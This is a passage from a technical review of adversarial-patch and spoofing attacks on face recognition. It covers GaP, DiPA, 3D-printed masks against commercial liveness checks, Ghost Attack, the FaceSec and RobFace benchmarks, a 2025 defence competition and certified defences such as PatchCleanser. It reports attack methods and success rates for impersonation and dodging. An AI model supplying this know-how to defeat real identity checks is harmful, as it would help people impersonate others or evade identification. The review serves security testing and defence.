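The larger problem is that the camera test had no controls. The volunteers did not wear a strip of somebody else's forehead or a blank patch, and the paper gives no error rate for their bare faces in the videos. In the file tests, the forehead strip defeated FaceNet 68.2% of the time without any optimisation, so the camera test does not show how much of the success rate of 92% or more there came from the optimised pattern. The test is fair evidence that GaP still works against ArcFace when printed, because the controls had little effect on ArcFace even in files.

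Ten people is also a small sample, even with many video frames, because neighbouring frames of the same person are nearly identical. In its limitations, the paper describes the test as indoor, although its results include outdoor videos. It also leaves open whether GaP works on commercial systems.

Physical tests of patches that hide people from person detectors have a similar problem. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises them for presenting isolated successes. Its own tests use controlled light and compare each patch with a blank screen and with random noise. The same controls would have settled much of the doubt about GaP.

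### Patches on a phone screen

DiPA, the phone-screen attack by Leonenkova and colleagues, needs no printing. Five volunteers held the phone near their mouths. Each had five personal patches for each method and tried every patch five times, for a total of 125 trials per method.

On the commercial camera, DiPA stopped the system from naming the right person in 56% of trials with a penalty on abrupt changes between pixels, and in 48% without it. Three earlier attacks shown on the same screen succeeded in 24% to 28%. The smoother version of DiPA did better even though one stated advantage of a screen is that the patch doesn't need the smoothness that printing requires. But the difference was ten trials out of 125, with only five people, so it may be chance.

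A phone in front of the mouth hides part of the face, which might cause some failures regardless of the pattern on the screen. Leonenkova and colleagues state that the camera still handled the person correctly when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, but they give no numbers. The earlier attacks can serve as a rough control. They succeeded about half as often with the same phone in the same place, so the phone alone cannot account for DiPA's result.

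For Face++, the team reports only the average similarity between the clean and the patched face. The average was 0.755 for the better version of DiPA and 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier attacks. As in the EAP tests on commercial services, these averages do not give a success rate.

DiPA is still better evidence for transfer than GaP, because the target was a commercial product with its own lens, detector and network. But it covers only dodging on one camera, and the team did not test the manufacturer's proprietary defences.

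### With the spoofing checks switched on

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the strongest test of impersonation against complete products, in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. They used surrogate models to compute shaped and coloured face pieces, then 3D-printed them and stuck them on volunteers' faces. They preferred a shape that covers the eyes and nose and leaves most of the rest of the face visible.

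They first tried the pieces on four commercial PAD services, which each accepted between 41 and 48 of 50 attacks as live faces. They then tested two phones and two access-control systems, all of which combine recognition with spoofing checks. One device let the attacker in as the victim in 23 of 50 cases, and the other three did so in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 cases each.

The small samples leave the rates uncertain. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and for 23 in 50 from about 32% to 61%. Even the lower bounds are far too high for a lock. The optimisation started from the victim's own face shape, and the main results include no test of an unoptimised printed copy of the victim's features, so some of the attacks might have worked just because the piece looked like the victim.

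Yang and colleagues also compared seven earlier physical attacks. None had more than 30 physical tests, and only one was tested against a commercial PAD system. Their example images show that a flat patch looks unnatural to depth and infrared sensors, which some products use. A paper sticker may therefore do worse than a 3D print against those products, but they give no rate for this.

A PAD module's performance against photos and masks doesn't reliably predict its performance against a new kind of patch. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have found significantly higher error rates for attacks that were absent from a detector's training data. The paper studies a very simple attack, a shirt with a face printed on it.

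### A reflected face

Ghost Attack uses a stage illusion from the nineteenth century, in which a slanted pane of glass reflects a hidden figure into the scene. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, put the glass between the camera and the attacker's face and let it reflect a tablet that showed the victim. The recorded image is then

$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1-R)\cdot I_{\text{attacker}} + R\cdot I_{\text{victim}}$$

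where $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects, here about 9%. This is the formula for a patched image, except that $R$ replaces the mask $M$ and has the same small value everywhere.

The reflection covers the whole face, and the attacker cannot set any pixel to a chosen value. The reflected image is an ordinary, unoptimised photo of the victim, so there is no surrogate model and, in that sense, nothing to transfer. Ghost Attack is not an adversarial patch by the definition used so far, but it poses much the same problem for a tester because it needs no access to the target and leaves the attacker's own face in view.

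An earlier paper, *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), described patterns that were optimised like a patch but projected onto the face as light. Preliminary tests covered 50 people. A laboratory that tested only wearable objects would miss both this attack and the previous one.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka recorded 100 identities and evaluated 8,482 video frames on five public recognition networks. They report success as IAPAR, which the standards define as the share of impersonation attempts that get through a whole system, but they apply it to the recognition network alone. These are their results at an FMR of 1%.

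| Network | IAPAR, per frame | Frames matched to the reflected victim | Videos with at least one accepted frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 13.67% | 0.00% | 81% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 7.26% | 27% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 5.52% | 22% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 2.84% | 19% |
| MagFace | 0.04% | 0.00% | 2% |

ArcFace never matched the attacker to the victim, although it looks like the most vulnerable network. It matched the blended face to uninvolved people instead. Such matches also make up most of the paper's headline figure, an IAPAR of 32.75% for ArcFace at an FMR of 5%, of which only 6.73 percentage points were matches to the victim. Chance matches are likely at such a loose threshold. If comparisons were independent, a search through 98 uninvolved people would produce at least one false match about 99% of the time ($1-0.95^{98}$). The 7.26% for buffalo_l is more convincing evidence of impersonation,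 but even that is at an FMR 100 times higher than NIST allows.

The last column shows that the attack succeeds far more often when the attacker needs only one good frame from a video of 12 to 15 seconds than when each frame is counted separately. MagFace withstood the attack best, but it also failed to recognise 14.81% of the genuine faces in the test.

The results for PAD are much weaker evidence. At full strength, three PAD models accepted 79.5% to 94.5% of the attack frames as live, but Fitzsimmons and Czajka used photos on a laptop screen instead of live people so that others could repeat the test. A photo on a screen is itself one of the oldest spoofs, and the same models already accepted 89.75% to 95% of these photos without the reflection. Two of the three accepted fewer frames once the reflection appeared.

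The laptop also made the attack easier to control. The team dimmed it until the tablet was up to ten times as bright, which strengthened the reflection. A living attacker would have to keep their own face dark enough to get the same effect. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests with people would not change their conclusions. That may be true of the recognition networks, but there is little reason to assume it is true of PAD, and they used no camera that measures depth.

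They also tested four detectors for morphing, a fraud in which someone blends photos of two people so that both can use one passport. At a fixed operating point, these detectors missed 16% to 61% of the attack frames. But the frames almost never matched both people, so they would have been of little use as morphs.

### Why the recognition network alone is not enough

Of the tests with real cameras, only the one by Yang and colleagues combined impersonation, living attackers, commercial products and working PAD.

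| Study | Goal | In front of the camera | Target | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | dodging | 20 people | 10 public networks | none |
| *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (GaP) | dodging | 10 people | 2 public networks | none |
| Leonenkova and colleagues (DiPA) | dodging | 5 people | 1 commercial camera | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | impersonation | 50 pairs of attacker and victim | 4 commercial devices | on |
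| Fitzsimmons and Czajka (Ghost Attack) | impersonation | photos of 100 people | 5 public networks | 3 models, scored separately |

Separate tests of the components cannot replace a test of the whole. Suppose the recognition network matches a share $m$ of patched attackers to the victim, and the PAD module accepts a share $q$ of the same attackers as live. The share $s$ that gets through both must satisfy

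$$\max(0,\; m+q-1)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min(m,q)$$

For example, if $m$ is 30% and $q$ is 80%, $s$ could be anything from 10% to 30%. Multiplying the two rates gives 24%, but this is the right value for $s$ only if the two decisions are independent. With a patch they may well not be, because a bolder pattern may move the similarity score further and also be easier for PAD to spot.

For impersonation, the attack's success rate against the recognition network alone is therefore an upper limit for that set of captured images, because PAD can only lower it. In dodging, by contrast, the attacker succeeds if any component prevents a match. The detector may miss the face, PAD may reject it, or the network may fail to match it. Each added component gives the attacker another way to succeed, although a PAD rejection doesn't help the attacker if the operator treats it as an alarm and sends somebody to look.

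## FaceSec, RobFace and an open competition: how researchers measure robustness

The studies described so far used different photos, thresholds and methods, so their success rates are little help in deciding which of two products is safer. A fair comparison requires running the same attacks on both products under the same conditions. Researchers have proposed a framework of attack classes (FaceSec) and a ready-made suite of test images (RobFace), and a 2025 competition compared defences on hidden data. All three use image files, so the results apply to the software and not to a complete product with a camera.

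### FaceSec's attack classes

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, describe each attack by four properties.

| Property | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of perturbation | faint noise over the whole photo; an eyeglass frame; stickers on the cheeks and forehead; a face mask with a grid of coloured squares |
| Knowledge of the target | none; its training photos; its architecture; both |
| Goal | dodging; impersonation |
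| Capability | a separate pattern for each photo; one pattern for a whole batch of photos |

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers, without the parameters it learns in training. The grid on the mask is coarse because nobody can print fine detail on cloth.

Each attack class combines one option from each row, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 classes. Tong and colleagues did not test them all. They left the 16 classes that combine impersonation with a shared pattern as an open problem. Their tests of shared dodging patterns also seem to assume full knowledge of the target, because the results for a batch of one photo nearly match the full-knowledge results.

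An attacker who knows both the architecture and the training photos can rebuild the target and attack the copy, which amounts to a white-box attack. At the other three levels of knowledge, the attacker uses a transfer attack, with a better or worse surrogate. The team simulated an unknown architecture by computing the patterns on a combination of the other four architectures in the study, and unknown training data by training the surrogate on different photos.

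A laboratory could use such classes to state exactly which attacks a certificate covers. The classes do not measure how much time or money an attack takes, which some certification schemes rate separately as attack potential.

### What the architecture is worth to an attacker

The five systems were VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace, all public networks. For the main experiment, Tong and colleagues turned each into a closed-set system, which can recognise only the people in its training photos. They used 150 training photos of each of 100 people. The table shows how often dodging succeeded, averaged over the five systems.

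| Attack | No knowledge | Training photos | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frame | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Attackers using wearable patterns gained a lot from knowing the architecture but little from having the training photos. The gap was largest for stickers against FaceNet, where attacks succeeded 1% of the time with the training photos and 92% with the architecture. Results for faint noise were less consistent. Against the middle-sized ArcFace, it worked slightly better with the training photos (90%) than with the architecture (81%).

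Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker significantly more than knowing its training data. If so, a vendor gains some protection by keeping the architecture secret, and a tester who doesn't know it should use surrogate models with many different architectures.

But the comparison has a flaw. Tong and colleagues made each closed-set network by taking the public model with the same architecture and training it further on the 100 people. If they built the surrogates in the same way, as the paper suggests, then a surrogate with the target's architecture also started from the same parameters as the target. "Knowing the architecture" would then mean having an earlier version of the target, which is much more than an attacker could learn from a product description.

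In its appendix, *FACESEC* reports a cleaner test on open-set systems, which compare embeddings and can therefore enrol anyone. The team trained a surrogate with the FaceNet architecture on a different photo collection. Faint noise computed on this surrogate fooled the original FaceNet 94% of the time. Between ArcFace networks, which share training data but differ in size, the rate was only around 50%. With face masks, however, knowing the architecture and knowing the training data were about equally useful, and stickers rarely worked with either. The evidence that knowing the architecture helps more is therefore strong for faint noise but much weaker for patterns that somebody could wear.

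### Near zero, but only for the tested method

Impersonation was far harder. Attackers with no knowledge of the closed-set targets succeeded with wearable patterns in at most 2% of cases, and often in none, while attackers with full knowledge succeeded with the same kinds of pattern in 50% to 100%. Each rate comes from 100 test photos, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

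When the attacker had to work on a surrogate, the wearable patterns mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time against the open-set systems. This may not hold for all eyeglass frames, since GenAP's, from the same year, succeeded on unseen public networks in at least 24.5% of the CelebA-HQ pairs. The two experiments used different thresholds and photos, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it may partly reflect how the frames were made. Tong and colleagues optimised theirs pixel by pixel, without a face generator.

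Tong and colleagues tried to improve transfer by combining several surrogates and adding momentum, which smooths the search direction from one step to the next. On the closed-set VGGFace, this raised the dodging rate for faint noise from 8% to 51%, but only from 17% to 28% for eyeglass frames and from 2% to 6% for stickers. They describe effective transfer of such patches as an open problem. An attack class can therefore have a low measured rate only because the tester has no good method for it yet.

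The results for dodging on open-set systems are more worrying, because most commercial products are open-set. At a threshold corresponding to an FMR of 1 in 1,000, attackers with no knowledge of the target defeated VGGFace in 79% of cases and FaceNet in 54% using eyeglass frames, and in 67% and 62% using masks. The paper gives no rate for a blank mask or a plain frame, so some of this success may come from covering the face.

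### One pattern for many faces

An attacker who wants to sell printed glasses needs a pattern that works for many customers. To find one, Tong and colleagues solve

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{i=1,\dots,N}\ \ell\big(S(x_i^{adv}),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i^{adv}$ is the $i$-th photo with the shared pattern $p$ added, $y_i$ is the person it shows, and $\ell$ measures how far the system $S$ is from recognising that person. In each round, the program improves the pattern for the photo on which the pattern currently works worst.

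On the smallest closed-set ArcFace, a separate eyeglass frame for each photo succeeded every time, but a single frame shared by 20 photos succeeded in only 8% of cases. A mask shared by 20 photos worked on 67% of them. On the open-set version of the same network, the shared frame succeeded in 67% of cases and the shared mask in 92%.

Printing one frame and trying it on 20 volunteers is much cheaper than computing and printing 20 frames, but in the closed-set case a laboratory using the cheaper test would have measured an 8% success rate for an attack that can reach 100%.

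The team also tested whether a defence against one class of attack protects against others. They retrained all five closed-set systems with DOA, a published method that trains the network on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. In its inventors' tests, DOA had greatly improved VGGFace's resistance to eyeglass frames. After the team's retraining, VGGFace withstood more than 70% of the attacks with glasses and stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. In FaceNet, the success rate of masks fell from 100% to 24%, but the defence did much less against glasses and stickers. Resistance to one class of attack is therefore poor evidence of resistance to another. Even after retraining, masks succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five systems.

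### RobFace: one set of images for every system

FaceSec's strongest attacks require the parameters or a faithful copy of the network, and the tester has to search for altered images again for each new system. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) proposes RobFace, a method that does the search once and reuses the results, because many altered images fool more than one network.

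The researchers first choose a kind of change and a limit, such as glasses that cover no more than 5% of the image. They then take 6,000 pairs of photos from public collections and alter one photo in each pair over 100 rounds, using the gradient of a single surrogate, an ArcFace network. The program saves an altered photo only if it affects the surrogate's similarity score more than every earlier version, so the collection ranges from weak attacks to strong ones. For glasses, this produced about 600,000 candidates.

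Most of these images are of little use, so the next step is to select a small set $T$ from them. For this, Zhang and Sun need a reference. They attack five known networks directly with PGD, a standard white-box method, and record the share $r(h)$ of photo pairs on which each network $h$ withstands the attack. The score of the same network on a candidate set is

$$\tilde r_T(h) = \frac{\text{number of altered pairs in } T \text{ that } h \text{ judges correctly}}{\text{number of altered pairs in } T}$$

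A genetic algorithm searches for the set $T$ on which $\tilde r_T$ and $r$ have the highest correlation across the five networks. It repeatedly recombines and modifies the best selections found so far. Two other terms in the objective favour images that fool many networks and sets that separate the networks clearly. For glasses, the search ended with 2,334 images.

After that, anyone can run the suite on a new system and count the correct answers. This requires no gradients, search or access to the system's internals. On average, the suite took between 14 seconds and 3 minutes per kind of change, depending on the network, compared with 19 minutes to almost 4 hours for PGD.

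The published version, RobFace-01, covers eight kinds of change: glasses, face masks, two forms of faint noise, lighting, pose, age and lens distortion. The paper also illustrates a square patch, but RobFace-01 doesn't include one.

### How closely the suite tracks a direct attack

Zhang and Sun compared the suite with PGD on nine published networks, including FaceNet, ArcFace and the much smaller LightCNN. A correlation of 1 would mean the two measurements lie exactly on a straight line. Zhang and Sun report correlations of 0.99 for masks, lighting, pose and age; 0.97 for lens distortion; 0.92 and 0.97 for the two forms of noise; and 0.90 for glasses.

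These figures include the five networks that the algorithm used to select the images, where a close match is expected. The average correlation on the unseen networks alone was about as high, at 0.95, but the paper gives their number as three (nine minus five would leave four). Two unrelated measurements would reach a correlation of 0.95 or more about one time in ten with three networks, and about one time in forty with four. The agreement across eight kinds of change makes chance a less likely explanation, but the sample of networks is still very small.

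Another experiment in the paper shows how easily the selection can go wrong. When Zhang and Sun removed the two additional terms, the correlation for glasses was 1.0 on the five selection networks but −0.83 on the unseen ones, meaning the suite ranked the unseen networks almost in reverse order. When they instead replaced the gradual generation of images with random glasses, the correlation over all nine networks fell from 0.90 to 0.19.

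A high correlation also does not mean that the scores agree. Suppose three systems withstand 20%, 40% and 60% of direct attacks and score 70%, 80% and 90% on the suite. The correlation is exactly 1, but a buyer who takes the 90% literally would greatly overestimate the best system's robustness. For lighting, the paper likewise notes a visible gap between the two measurements despite the correlation of 0.99. RobFace is therefore better suited to ranking systems than to showing that an attack success rate is below some limit, as a certificate would normally have to do.

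The score also combines two attack goals, hiding a person's identity and impersonating someone else. The photo pairs include both matching and non-matching faces, and every wrong answer on an altered photo counts equally, so the score doesn't show the separate impersonation rate that a bank would need.

### Leaked images and new seeds

A vendor who obtains a fixed set of test images can train the product on them. When Zhang and Sun tried this with AttentionNet, one of their nine networks, its score for glasses on the public suite rose from 0 to 98%.

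Their remedy is to keep part of the process secret. The genetic algorithm starts from a random selection, so a different seed produces a different set of images. On a set made with a new seed, the retrained network scored 52%, noticeably below the inflated score. Zhang and Sun consider the remaining gain over the original score of 0 a real improvement, since training on adversarial images is a well-known defence.

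That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The new set came from the same pool, so its faces came from the same 6,000 pairs and were altered with the same method on the same surrogate. The network may have learned to handle this one style of altered image without becoming harder to fool in other ways. Attacking the retrained network directly with PGD would have helped settle the question, but the paper reports no such test.

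The same issue limits the value of a secret seed, which hides which images the algorithm selected but not how the pool was generated. Zhang and Sun have published their code and benchmarks, so a determined vendor could generate a similar pool and train on all of it. They also point out that the number of possible suites grows very quickly, because a tester can combine different versions of each kind of change. Ten versions of each of eight changes would give 100 million suites. But a vendor who only cares about glasses would still face just ten versions of that test.

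A secret set is safer if it also uses unpublished photos, a different surrogate and attack methods that the vendor has not seen.

### Old attacks and unfamiliar systems

A suite also becomes outdated even if nobody leaks it. Face++ would have had a perfect score for dodging on a suite made only with the simplest pixel method of 2021, even though GenAP defeated the same service in most cases.

Zhang and Sun reply that a tester can add new kinds of change and replace PGD with a stronger attack. On a 64-core processor, they needed a little under eight hours to generate the candidates for one kind of change and about two more to select the images, not counting the direct attacks on the reference networks. A laboratory could easily repeat this every few months. Finding out which new attacks belong in the suite is harder.

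Even with renewal, a system that differs from the surrogates may score too high, simply because it relies on other features and so reacts less to the altered images. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier benchmark for faint noise, provides some evidence for this. It used each of 15 networks in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the others. Attacks transferred well between networks from the same architecture family and least well from FaceNet, which has an unusual architecture and training objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that designers could use unusual networks, which would be harder to attack with images computed on common ones.

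In their white-box tests, where the attacker has full access to the network, changing each pixel by about 1.2 of its 255 steps was typically enough to hide a person from FaceNet. Only one of the other 14 networks required less, though FaceNet was among the more resistant to impersonation. An unusual architecture can therefore make attacks harder to transfer without making the network robust against dodging, and testing only with transferred images would not show the difference. The advantage would last only until an attacker found a similar surrogate.

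Zhang and Sun's tests on unseen networks partly answer this objection, since their suite ranked those networks well. But they tested only published research models and no commercial products. A proprietary system may differ more from the surrogate than any network they tested.

### The 2025 competition

The Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition, held for a biometrics conference in 2025, used hidden test data from the start. The organisers made all the attacks, and the entrants only built defences (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*). The organisers computed the optimised attacks on a public ArcFace network, without access to the entrants' models, so these were transfer attacks.

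The entrants received clean photos, altered versions made with ten attack methods, and the software to make more. For the final evaluation, the organisers used a private collection of good-quality photos similar to those in visa applications. They ran four attacks on it:

- SI-FGSM, which computes noise that still works when the brightness of the image changes or, in the organisers' description, its scale
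- PI-FGSM, which concentrates the noise in small areas
- a grid of black lines over the face
- a change to the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves obvious visual artefacts

Of the four attacks, only PI-FGSM had been among the ten training attacks. The last two are not optimised against a network, and the organisers used them only for dodging. None of the four imitates anything a person could wear, such as glasses or a sticker.

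The competition had two tracks. In the detection track, the software had to tell altered photos from clean ones. In the resilience track, it had to keep recognising people correctly. Five teams appear in the published results.

The organisers ranked detectors on four measures and added up the ranks. The winning detector, from the BioLab team, missed 0.19% of the altered photos and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the clean ones. It had learned to tell the ten training attacks apart and combined its ten scores into a single decision. A second version from the same team missed slightly fewer attacks, 0.16%, but flagged 17% of clean photos, which at a border gate would mean a false alarm for about one traveller in six.

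Adding up ranks can hide large differences. The last-placed detector labelled every photo as clean, so it missed every attack but ranked first on false alarms because it raised none. Its ranks added up to 16, compared with 13 for the detector just above it, which missed only 0.49% of attacks.

### What the defences had in common

In the resilience track, the organisers multiplied two terms:

$$\text{robustness score} = (1 - \text{EER}) \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

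EER is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are the same. ASR is the attack success rate. The best entry scored 0.51, the runner-up 0.42, and the last entry 0.24. A system that decided by coin toss would have an EER and an ASR of about 50% and score 0.25.

The winner, Team-Roma, blurred each photo slightly and passed it to FaceNet. The runner-up, Gradient Ascent, first cleaned up the photo with an image restoration network. The table shows the attack success rates for the best entry from each team.

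| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black grid, dodging | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Most significant bits, dodging | 82% | 100% | 95% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 41% | 28% | 41% |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6% | 11% | 47% |

The two crude attacks did far more damage than the optimised ones, partly because they change the photo so heavily. The results may therefore reflect general image quality as much as weakness to adversarial patterns. SaeidUCC's relatively good result on the black grid is misleading, because its system could barely recognise anyone even without an attack (its EER on clean photos was 39%).

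These rates are also far from what a login system would need. The winner's EER on clean photos was 4.11%, whereas NIST requires an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and the paper states no threshold for the attack success rate. The rule on training data is also unclear. The paper says all models were trained only on the supplied data, but also describes the winning FaceNet as pretrained on another photo collection.

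The competition found a weakness shared by several defences, which running a suite on a single product cannot reveal. Three teams with quite different defences (blurring, image restoration and adversarial training) all failed on a black grid. The grid also caused the most trouble in the detection track, where Team-Roma's detector had separated altered from clean photos almost perfectly on the other attacks. One product's failure could be due to a mistake by its vendor, but when independent designs share a weakness, a tester has good reason to expect it in other products and to add the attack to the standard set.

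But the organisers had chosen the attacks in advance and kept them secret from the entrants, and nobody adjusted them to the finished defences. An attacker who knew that Team-Roma blurred its photos could include the same blur in the optimisation, much as Croft and colleagues recomputed attacks over several face detectors. The team's low impersonation rates of 6% and 20% therefore apply only to attackers who did not prepare for the blur. A second round with outside teams would have tested the best defences against attackers who did prepare, and could have produced higher rates.

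## PatchCleanser: a mathematical guarantee against any patch up to a given size

The best defences in the 2025 competition might well fail against an attacker who prepares for them. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that works on at least some photos even if the attacker prepares for it. The defence repeatedly covers part of the photo with a plain block and compares the network's answers. For any photo that passes a certain check, *PatchCleanser* proves that no single patch up to a stated size can change the final answer, wherever the patch is and whatever it shows.

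PatchCleanser was designed for image classification, in which a network assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Face verification has no such list, so the method must be adapted before it can guarantee anything about a login.

### A set of masks that covers every patch

A defender who knew where the patch was could black it out and classify the rest of the picture. Without that knowledge, the defender has to try many places, but trying all of them would be slow because a 24 by 24 pixel block has about 40,000 possible positions in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. PatchCleanser therefore uses a small number of larger blocks, called masks, placed so that at least one covers the whole patch.

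Take one side of the picture, $n$ pixels long, a patch up to $w$ pixels wide, and a budget of $k$ masks. The step $d$ from one mask to the next and the width $b$ of each mask are

$$d = \left\lceil \frac{n-w+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad b = w + d - 1$$

Neighbouring masks then overlap by at least $w-1$ pixels. A patch that extends past the end of one mask must start inside the next, which covers it completely.

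For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, and six masks along each side, the formula gives a step of 33 pixels and a mask width of 64. The full set has 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser decides on a label as follows:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 resulting pictures. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
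2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the answer stays the same in all of these two-mask pictures, it returns that minority answer.
3. If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer.

Most masks leave the patch visible, and the attacker may control the answers for all those pictures, so a simple majority vote would not be enough. The second round checks whether an answer stays the same when another mask is added. A second mask should not change the answer if the first already hid the patch, but if the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it and the answer should change.

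### Why no permitted patch can change the answer

Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ a clean photo with the true label $y$, and $x \odot m_i$ the same photo with the area under mask $m_i$ blacked out. PatchCleanser certifies the photo if

$$F(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

The case $i=j$ covers pictures with a single mask. With 36 masks, there are 36 such pictures and 630 with two different masks, so the tester has to classify 666 pictures.

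Now suppose that an attacker adds a patch and so turns $x$ into $x'$. Some mask $m_*$ covers the patch. The two photos differ only under the patch, so they become identical once $m_*$ is in place. Every picture that includes $m_*$ therefore gets the answer $y$, whatever the other mask is. This rules out each way in which PatchCleanser could return a wrong answer:

- The first round cannot agree on a wrong answer, because the picture masked with $m_*$ gets the answer $y$.
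- A wrong minority answer cannot survive the second round, because $m_*$ is one of the second masks and changes the answer to $y$.
- PatchCleanser cannot fall back on a wrong majority either. In that case $y$ would have been a minority answer under $m_*$, it would have survived every second mask, and PatchCleanser would already have returned it.

This proof does not depend on the patch's content, so it holds however the attacker computed the patch and whatever they knew about the network. It therefore covers transfer attacks without separate treatment. The guarantee applies only if the product runs the whole masking procedure, not just the network.

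The certificate also puts an upper bound on the attack success rate, which attack tests cannot do. If a share $c$ of the test photos passes the check, permitted patches can succeed against the defended system on at most a share $1-c$ of the photos.

### How many photos pass the check

Xiang and colleagues tried PatchCleanser with three types of network, and the table shows results for the best, a vision transformer. Clean accuracy is the share of unpatched photos that the defended system classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that also passes the check.

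| Photo collection | Classes | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 10 | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The defence reduces accuracy on clean photos only slightly, since the same network without it scored 84.8% on ImageNet. The best earlier certified defence had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a 2% patch.

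For that patch size, the system gets 16.1% of the ImageNet photos wrong even without a patch, 62.1% are provably safe, and the remaining 21.8% are undecided. Some of the undecided photos may also be safe, because passing the check is sufficient but not necessary for safety.

Certified accuracy falls when the attacker can use a larger patch, choose its shape, or add a second one. It was 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, which covers a quarter of the picture. In a test on 500 ImageNet photos, it was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% for any rectangle of up to the same area, and 45.8% for two 1% squares.

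Masking also takes time. With 36 masks, the defended network needed 0.67 seconds per photo. A much smaller set cut this to 0.08 seconds but reduced certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Certified accuracy is still measured on a sample of photos, and Xiang and colleagues don't claim to guarantee the answer for individual photos in use. If 300 randomly chosen photos all pass the check, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of similar photos would pass. "Similar" now refers only to the people, the light and the camera, so an attacker can't undermine the estimate by inventing a new way to compute patches.

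Later researchers have mostly built on the same procedure. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the computation, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the proof to pictures with several labels. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) describes a network trained entirely on masked pictures. The proof applies unchanged to this network because it does not depend on the training method.

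### Certifying a photo that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's check requires a clean photo and its true label. An operator who receives a photo at login has neither, but can use the network's own answer as the label and test whether it stays the same under every pair of masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a successful attack on a certified photo always fails this test, because masking the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the one the patch produced.

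Their own method uses up to four masks. It looks for a first mask under which the model's answer stays the same whichever three further masks are added. If it finds one, that answer must match the model's answer for the clean photo, provided that the incoming photo is either clean or carries a single patch of the permitted size. The further masks are needed because the clean original is unknown, so the proof has to cover every photo that differs from the incoming one by one patch, including the original.

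Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photos with actual patches and compared MRCert with PatchCURE. They also measured both methods on clean photos.

| | MRCert, 16-pixel patch | PatchCURE, 16-pixel patch | MRCert, 32-pixel patch | PatchCURE, 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked photos with the right answer | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Correct and certified, where the patch had fooled the bare network | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |
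| Clean photos certified | 57.8% | 63.5% | 39.5% | 53.4% |

MRCert can confirm some answers on patched photos, which PatchCURE cannot do, but it recovers the right answer less often and certifies fewer clean photos. Only 15.6% of the clean ImageNet photos met its strictest condition for a 32-pixel patch, under which the photo and every patched version of it are guaranteed a certificate.

An operator could use such a certificate to decide when to also ask for a PIN. But the certificate only guarantees that the answer matches the one the network would give for the clean photo. If the network would have mistaken the person for somebody else without a patch, MRCert may certify that wrong answer.

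### Checking the network's arithmetic

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, prove robustness without masking the input. They calculate how far a patch could raise the score of a chosen wrong class above that of the right one. If the largest possible difference is zero or less, no permitted patch can cause that mistake.

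They divide the picture into small groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most $k$ groups. Within each group $g$, the change $\delta_g$ may have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, where length means the square root of the summed squares. Searching over all choices of groups is slow, so they replace the limits on individual groups with a limit on the total:

$$\sum_g \|\delta_g\|_2 \le k\varepsilon$$

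This allows every attack the original attacker could make, plus some others, so a proof for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. The method simplifies the network's arithmetic in the same cautious way. On tiny test networks, the new limit took less than 3% of the computing time of a search over groups and raised the calculated difference by only 0.34% on average.

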